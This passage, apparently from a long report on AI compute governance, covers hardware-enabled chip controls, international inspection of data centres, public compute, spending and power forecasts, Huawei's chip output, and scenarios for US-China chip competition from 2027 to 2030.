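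The most ambitious design, FlexHEG, adds a secure, tamper-resistant processor that can enforce many kinds of rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a strong enough version would make location checks unnecessary, because the rules would apply wherever the chip was. But present chips are probably not secure enough for some of these controls. For example, the H100 appears to have protection against reinstalling older software, but according to the paper, this protection probably would not withstand a determined attack.

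New hardware takes years to design, and chips already sold would remain free of the limits for as long as developers kept using them.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that any built-in means of disabling a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged trust in the systems that used it.

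These are good arguments against remote shutdown. Nvidia's chips run hospital scanners and air traffic systems as well as language models, and a thief who gained the ability to disable them could do enormous harm. The arguments are weaker against location checks, which don't give anyone control over the chip. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, says the bill would not recreate the Clipper Chip. Companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

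Chinese officials make no such distinction. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over concerns that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The agency's statement, quoted by TRT World, referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and asserted that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location, and remote shutdown technologies". Nvidia denied building any kill switch or backdoor into its chips.

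The accusation was convenient for the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but the worry behind it is reasonable. A Chinese bank cannot be sure that an American chip lacks a hidden control, and American politicians were openly discussing such controls. If the United States required them, customers in friendly countries might also wonder who could switch off their data centres. As of early December 2026, no American law required remote shutdown or licences inside chips.

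### Inspecting a rival's data centres

The measures described so far reach China mostly through the chips it buys from American companies. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit large training runs, each would need to check the other's data centres, including those with home-made chips. Such an agreement might work as follows:

1. Each state declares its data centres above a certain size and the chips in them.
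2. The other looks for undeclared sites, using satellite images, electricity data and records of chip production.
3. Inspectors visit the declared sites and count the chips.
4. They check what the chips have been computing, from stored records or with monitoring devices attached to the machines.

States can already do part of the second step without permission by using satellite images, but these give only rough figures. For example, Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site has a range far too wide for enforcing a precise limit.

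The fourth step is the hardest because an inspector who could see everything would also see trade secrets and perhaps military ones. In one proposal, the developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training. Inspectors choose a few stretches at random, repeat the calculations on a trusted computer and compare the results. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 760 H100s a little over five weeks, which is affordable. But both states would have to trust the computer used for the check, and the method can't detect a training run that the developer never declared.

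Nuclear inspections show the risk of relying on what states declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency once concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities. Avellar and Grunewald apply this lesson to chips and want inspections to be part of a wider system. AI is in some ways harder to check than uranium, because a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes and leave no physical trace.

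No agreement of this kind exists. Research on the idea is growing, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the ways to verify and enforce one. Inspectors would cost little compared with the billions spent on each large data centre. Persuading governments to accept foreign inspectors at sites that also serve their armed forces would be harder, and good technology alone won't be enough.

### Shared public compute

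Governments can also use computing power to widen access to AI. Sastry and colleagues include this under "allocation", which means influencing who can build AI and for what purposes. A government buys chips or pays for time on private ones, invites applications, and gives computing time to researchers, small companies or public bodies. It can attach conditions, such as safety tests or publication of results.

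Governments can give researchers access to computing power by building public clusters or subsidising time on private chips. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and California's 2025 AI law provided for planning a public cluster. India instead subsidises time on private chips. At 75 US cents per chip per hour, a university team could use 100 chips for a month for $54,000.

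These sums make a great difference to a university but barely affect the balance between leading developers. Isambard-AI has less than 0.4% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Public compute is therefore more useful for studying AI, including its risks, and for applications that companies neglect. Careless users could also benefit from it, so a public provider needs to check its customers as a commercial one does.

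Several states could pool their money in a joint project, which would give smaller countries access to larger machines. Sastry and colleagues also raise the possibility of a very large international project. If its members agreed to train the most powerful models only there, it would become a means of control as well as access. The members would then need ways to make sure nobody was training such models elsewhere.

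### What one state can do alone

The options differ greatly in how much they depend on a rival's consent.

| Option | What one state can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Registries and inspections | Register the chips its companies sell, and make inspections a condition of sale | Host governments' permission to inspect, and a rival's records of its own chips |
| Cloud customer checks | Regulate its own cloud companies, and some foreign ones through chip licences | Cooperation from clouds that use a rival's chips |
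| Training thresholds | Regulate developers that work or sell in its territory | A rival's agreement to regulate developers that do neither |
| Location verification | Require it for chips its companies design | A rival's agreement to include its own chips |
| Limits built into chips | Require them in new chips its companies design | A design that both sides trust |
| International verification | Watch large sites by satellite | A rival's consent to inspections |
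| Shared public compute | Pay for it | Partners, if it wants a joint project |

The states that could act alone differ from row to row. Britain or Brazil could adopt thresholds or pay for public compute, but only the United States could attach conditions to most of the world's AI chips. Its power to do so depends on buyers having no good alternative.

Whether the United States can govern computing power alone depends on its goal. It can keep China behind in AI on its own for as long as American chips remain much better and more plentiful than Chinese ones. But to prevent dangerous training everywhere, it would have to accept limits on American developers and persuade China to accept them too.

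Avellar and Grunewald hope that methods developed for export controls could later help verify international agreements. The technical experience would be useful, but Chinese officials have so far encountered these methods as part of an effort to deny China chips. They may be slow to trust the same methods in a treaty, especially if Americans still control the keys and servers.

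## 2027–2030: how the competition is expected to develop

Most forecasters expect American companies to keep buying AI chips faster than anyone else, limited more by the supply of memory and electricity than by money until at least 2028. Their estimates of global spending in 2030 differ by a factor of about two. Between 10 January and 17 February 2027, Washington and Beijing must each make decisions that could extend or end their trade truce.

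### Spending keeps outrunning the forecasts

In October 2025 the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce forecast in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) that eight large cloud companies, five American and three Chinese, would invest about $520 billion in 2026. By May 2026 it had added ByteDance and raised the total to $830 billion, in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). In October it raised the forecast again, to $957 billion. Adding ByteDance accounts for little of the increase. TrendForce relies heavily on the investment that companies announce, which kept rising.

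TrendForce first expected hyperscalers' capital expenditure to reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027, but in October it raised its forecast to more than $1.5 trillion (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Morgan Stanley expects eight companies to spend about $1.6 trillion that year (Insider Monkey, *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*). Fitzgerald (2026) draws on statements to investors in *Follow the CAPEX* and thinks Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone could spend a trillion dollars.

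Computing power will grow more slowly than spending because prices are rising. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) cites TrendForce's forecast that AI server revenue will climb from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise by almost 36%.

920 ÷ 479 ≈ 1.92

1.92 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.41

The average server would therefore cost about 41% more than in 2026, partly because it would be faster and partly because scarcer memory would be more expensive.

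Forecasts for 2030 differ more. Two research firms, Dell'Oro and Omdia, estimate spending in that year alone, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) adds up spending over all the years until then. The figures below come from TelecomTV's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*, IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* and 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026).

| Forecaster | Spending on data centres worldwide | Basis |
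|---|---|---|
| Dell'Oro, July 2026 | Over $3 trillion in 2030 | Company plans, expected power capacity and component costs |
| Omdia | Nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030 | Growth of 17% a year from 2025 |
| IEA, November 2026 | About $4 trillion in total by 2030 | Energy modelling, with satellite tracking of large sites |

Dell'Oro's figure in January had been only $1.7 trillion, according to Fibre Systems. The IEA's total looks low because it averages $800 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, less than TrendForce expects nine companies to invest in 2026 alone. Those companies also invest in things other than data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses, but that can't explain a gap that widens every year.

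Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic and nearly everyone else too cautious, with experienced forecasters and the public furthest off. Forecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it passed $100 billion in July. His results are a reason to take the upper ends of the ranges seriously, though they are a weaker guide to chips and power stations, because nobody can copy those like software.

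### Power

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand, up from 485 in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that use by AI data centres will triple. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency's November outlook gives a total of about 1,000. The IEA is much less certain about later years. In 2025 it projected between 700 and 1,700 terawatt-hours for 2035, depending on how fast people take up AI and how efficient it becomes.

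The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Together they would draw around 50 gigawatts, about equal to Britain's peak electricity demand (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The consultancy ABI Research expects all the world's AI data centres to reach only 43.6 gigawatts in 2031. Either ABI's forecast is too low or many of the 93 sites will open late, smaller than planned or not at all.

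Delays are already common. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. American developers who can't get a grid connection are building gas plants beside their data centres, and the IEA thinks these could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. Such a plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce. Dell'Oro also cites local opposition as an obstacle, and notes that one American state has temporarily banned new data centres.

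Dell'Oro lowered its forecast for only one region, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, citing slow power connections and permits. These delays make the proposal to give Europe 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 harder to achieve. China, by contrast, has spare power but too few chips to use it.

### Memory and packaging

The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to last until at least the end of 2027. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast in April that prices for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is made, would rise 125% over the year and that the shortage would run into 2027. Neither forecast gives a range. Both dates are plausible because a new memory factory takes years to build and HBM needs more silicon than ordinary memory, about three times as much per gigabyte according to Micron. Every extra stack of HBM for an AI chip therefore leaves less silicon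 for memory in phones and laptops.

Packaging is harder to forecast because TSMC says little about its future capacity. TrendForce's figure of 36% growth in server shipments is a rough guide, since AI servers need both packaging and HBM. It understates the growth in packaging and HBM because newer servers use more of both.

### How many chips China could make

Forecasts of Chinese AI chip output beyond 2026 are scarce and mostly concern Huawei. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans and concluded that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei has since announced a faster timetable, so 2% may be too low.

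Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. Chinese memory makers must replace that supply before Huawei can increase its output of chips with HBM.

Epoch AI puts 2026 output at 0.88 million H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. If Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year, Huawei would have to produce 116 million in 2030 to catch up.

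| Growth in Huawei's output | H100 equivalents in 2030 | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 4.5 million | 4% |
| Doubling every year | 14 million | 12% |
| Tripling every year | 71 million | 61% |

If Huawei's annual output doubled four times in a row, it would reach 14 million H100 equivalents, which is still less than Nvidia makes now. That would be about nine times the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre in 2026. A country with that many new chips a year can train very large models, even if its rival has more.

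### The calendar

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires, and with it China's suspension of controls on certain minerals and related technologies |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expires |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres abroad that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need American licences |
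| Early 2027 | The European Commission plans to choose the sites of its gigafactories |
| January 2028 | Taiwan elects a president |
| 2028 | A new EU budget begins, which is to supply €4 billion of the gigafactory money |
| Around June 2028 | An 18-month ban on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China would end, if it began in December 2026 |
| November 2028 | The United States elects a president |
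| 2030 | China's five-year plan ends, and European and Chinese targets fall due |

According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), the truce also suspends China's extra 24% tariff on American goods, its measures against 27 American companies and its special port fees on ships linked to the United States. If the truce lapses, all of these can return within weeks of the defence bill becoming law and just before the licence deadline.

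The Blackwell ban is in the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills in the House text of the defence bill. It would run for "at least 18 months", The Business Times reports, so Congress could extend it. The United States could still license the older H200 case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By the middle of 2028 Nvidia will be selling newer chips, and Blackwell will be a good chip of an earlier generation, as the H200 was in 2026. Nvidia will then have a strong case for selling Blackwell to China, during an American election campaign.

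The targets for 2030 differ in how binding they are. China's "AI Plus" plan sets an interim target of 70% use of agents and smart devices by 2027, and local officials will have to report progress. An adviser has proposed that Europe aim for 15% of world computing capacity, but this is not yet an official target. The EU has an official target of making 20% of the world's semiconductors by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors noted in 2025 that the Commission itself expected 11.7%.

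### What could make the contest harsher

Each American export control has left a gap, from the H800 and the H20 to chips rented abroad. The next gap may be chips rented inside the United States, which the November rule apparently does not cover. The defence bill would require Commerce Department licences for remote access to AI chips, according to 中财网's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026). Depending on its wording, this requirement could apply to chips in the United States as well as abroad.

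Once chips and cloud access are restricted, the obvious remaining ways around the controls are to download existing models or to train a new model on an existing one's answers. Controls on these would affect far more people than controls on chips. In 2019 Washington was restricting one company's suppliers, and by the end of 2026 it was asking data centre owners on several continents who their customers were. Officials could also decide that the remaining gaps are too small to be worth closing, though that rarely wins politicians votes.

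China usually retaliates by restricting mineral exports, and the growth of data centres gives it more leverage. The IEA warns that transformers and power electronics depend on materials from a few producers, notably China. AI servers can change their power draw by more than half within a second, so operators need batteries to smooth it, and data centres could hold 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. An American company might therefore have chips but have to wait for the equipment to run them. China's leverage weakens as other countries build refineries and battery plants, which gives Beijing some reason to use it early.

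American allies can come under pressure from both the United States and China. The MATCH Act would put American pressure on the Netherlands and Japan, and China has shown how it might respond. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China blocked exports from Nexperia's large packaging plant in Dongguan, and carmakers as far away as North America cut production because they lacked cheap, simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months. After that experience, it may be slow to follow American policy.

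When memory chips are scarce, selling AI chips to one country leaves fewer for others, which makes sales a political choice. This is why BIS made exporters certify that H200 sales to China would not delay American orders. Suppliers increasingly ask for payment in advance, which favours the largest buyers. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. A European gigafactory or an Indian start-up is a much smaller customer, and its government may feel it has to bargain with Washington or Seoul for priority.

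### Taiwan and the use of force

TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would stop most of the world's supply, including America's. TSMC has said that about 30% of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona, but not all of those factories will be running by 2030.

American export controls probably make a war over Taiwan slightly more likely. Analysts have long argued that Taiwan's chip factories protect it, because China would lose by destroying them. The controls weaken that argument because Chinese companies can no longer order their best AI chips from TSMC, so they have less to lose if its factories stop, while American companies have more to lose every year. But Chinese industry still buys enormous numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, and a decision about war would depend on much besides semiconductors.

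Existing chips would keep working, so the United States would hold its large lead in installed computing power for a few years while Chinese factories slowly added to China's stock. This gives both sides a reason to treat each other's data centres as military targets. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf have shown how vulnerable such sites are.

### What could ease it

A deal between the United States and China would be the quickest way out of the competition. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that he and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had met to see "if we could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two sides have proposed a $60 billion package of tariff cuts but have not settled it. They also discussed a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, and the September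 summit produced plans for communication on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

Ryan Hass of Brookings, quoted in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), said that Beijing would like to prolong "this fragile stability" for as long as it can. Continued stability would give China more time to build up its own chip industry, which is a reason for critics in Washington to oppose it. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke in November of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). If Congress bans Blackwell sales, Trump will no longer be able to offer the chips to China, although China's refusal of most H200s suggests that such offers would already give him less leverage than they once did.

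A glut of computing power would end the conflict over who gets chips, but there was no sign of one in late 2026. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had sold most of its capacity through 2027, that its prices for older Nvidia chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter, and that Oracle's chips were in use 97.9% of the time. Rising prices for chips that are several years old indicate a shortage.

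Funding for the boom looks less secure. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the cash they have left after investment, fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September. The IEA notes that data centres now depend on outside investors, and so on their confidence. If the leading AI companies earned less than those investors expect, they would cancel orders, and a few cancellations would matter because there are so few large buyers. A glut of chips would not necessarily ease political tensions. Nvidia would lobby harder to sell to China, and Chinese buyers could get more for their money on the black market.

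More efficient models could also make governments less vulnerable to a foreign cut-off. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. A government that wants a capable model for its hospitals, for example, would need fewer chips each year. So far, however, people have used the savings to do more, and total demand keeps rising. Reasoning, video and long agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Efficient methods also help states with more chips at least as much as those with fewer, so they would narrow the gap only if extra computing power stopped making models much more capable.

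Chinese chips might eventually become good and plentiful enough to make export controls pointless. This could happen long before Huawei matches Nvidia, because the controls lose most of their effect once Chinese developers can train the models they want on domestic chips. Huawei resuming its plans to sell AI chips abroad would be a good sign that this had happened, since it has none to spare for export until it can meet demand in China. A better sign would be Chinese developers voluntarily giving up smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

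### Two blocs, managed trade or negotiated limits

If the harsher pressures prevail, the world could divide into two technology blocs, each with its own chips, clouds and models. China would ban all American chips and permanently restrict mineral exports. The United States would extend its bans to equipment, servicing and perhaps models, and would expect its allies to do the same. Malaysia and the Gulf states would find it much harder to deal with both sides. China already requires state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. For some years, the Chinese bloc could offer other countries plenty of open models but very few chips to run them on.

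Under managed trade, governments would decide how much of each good crosses the border and at what price. The H200 rule, with its volume limit and 25% tariff, was an attempt at this, and so are China's two-month mineral suspensions. Such arrangements suit leaders who want something to offer at the next summit. But they are fragile because either side can stop at short notice, and companies can't plan a factory around a two-month promise. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip rules, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington to test the truce.

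Negotiated limits would go furthest. The United States and China would accept a ceiling on the largest training runs, or a ban on certain uses, and let each other check compliance. The one precedent is a modest agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which neither side can verify. The proposed incident channel would help in a crisis, but it would be a much smaller step than allowing inspectors into data centres. Governments have seldom accepted inspection of a technology they thought was about to give them the lead, so the two countries might agree to it only after a serious accident, or evidence that neither could control its own systems.

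| What to watch | Two blocs | Managed trade | Negotiated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truce after 10 January 2027 | It lapses | Short renewals | A longer agreement that includes AI |
| Licences for rentals after 17 February | BIS refuses most | BIS grants many, with caps or fees | Operators get them by accepting inspection |
| Chinese minerals | The export ban returns | Beijing renews the suspension a few months at a time | Beijing promises long-term supply |
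| Blackwell in mid-2028 | Congress extends the ban | Washington allows limited sales | Sales depend on verified use |
| Talks on AI | They stop | They deal with incidents only | Experts agree how to count computing power and check it |

At the end of 2026, most of the evidence fitted a pattern in which the US and Chinese governments managed trade while their industries grew further apart. Trump and Xi were still meeting and renewing their truce, while Chinese buyers turned to Huawei and Congress prepared bans that a president could not lift alone. The truce and the separation can coexist for a while, because a truce about soybeans and magnets does not depend on Nvidia selling anything in China. The truce may even last longer if the argument over chips is already settled.
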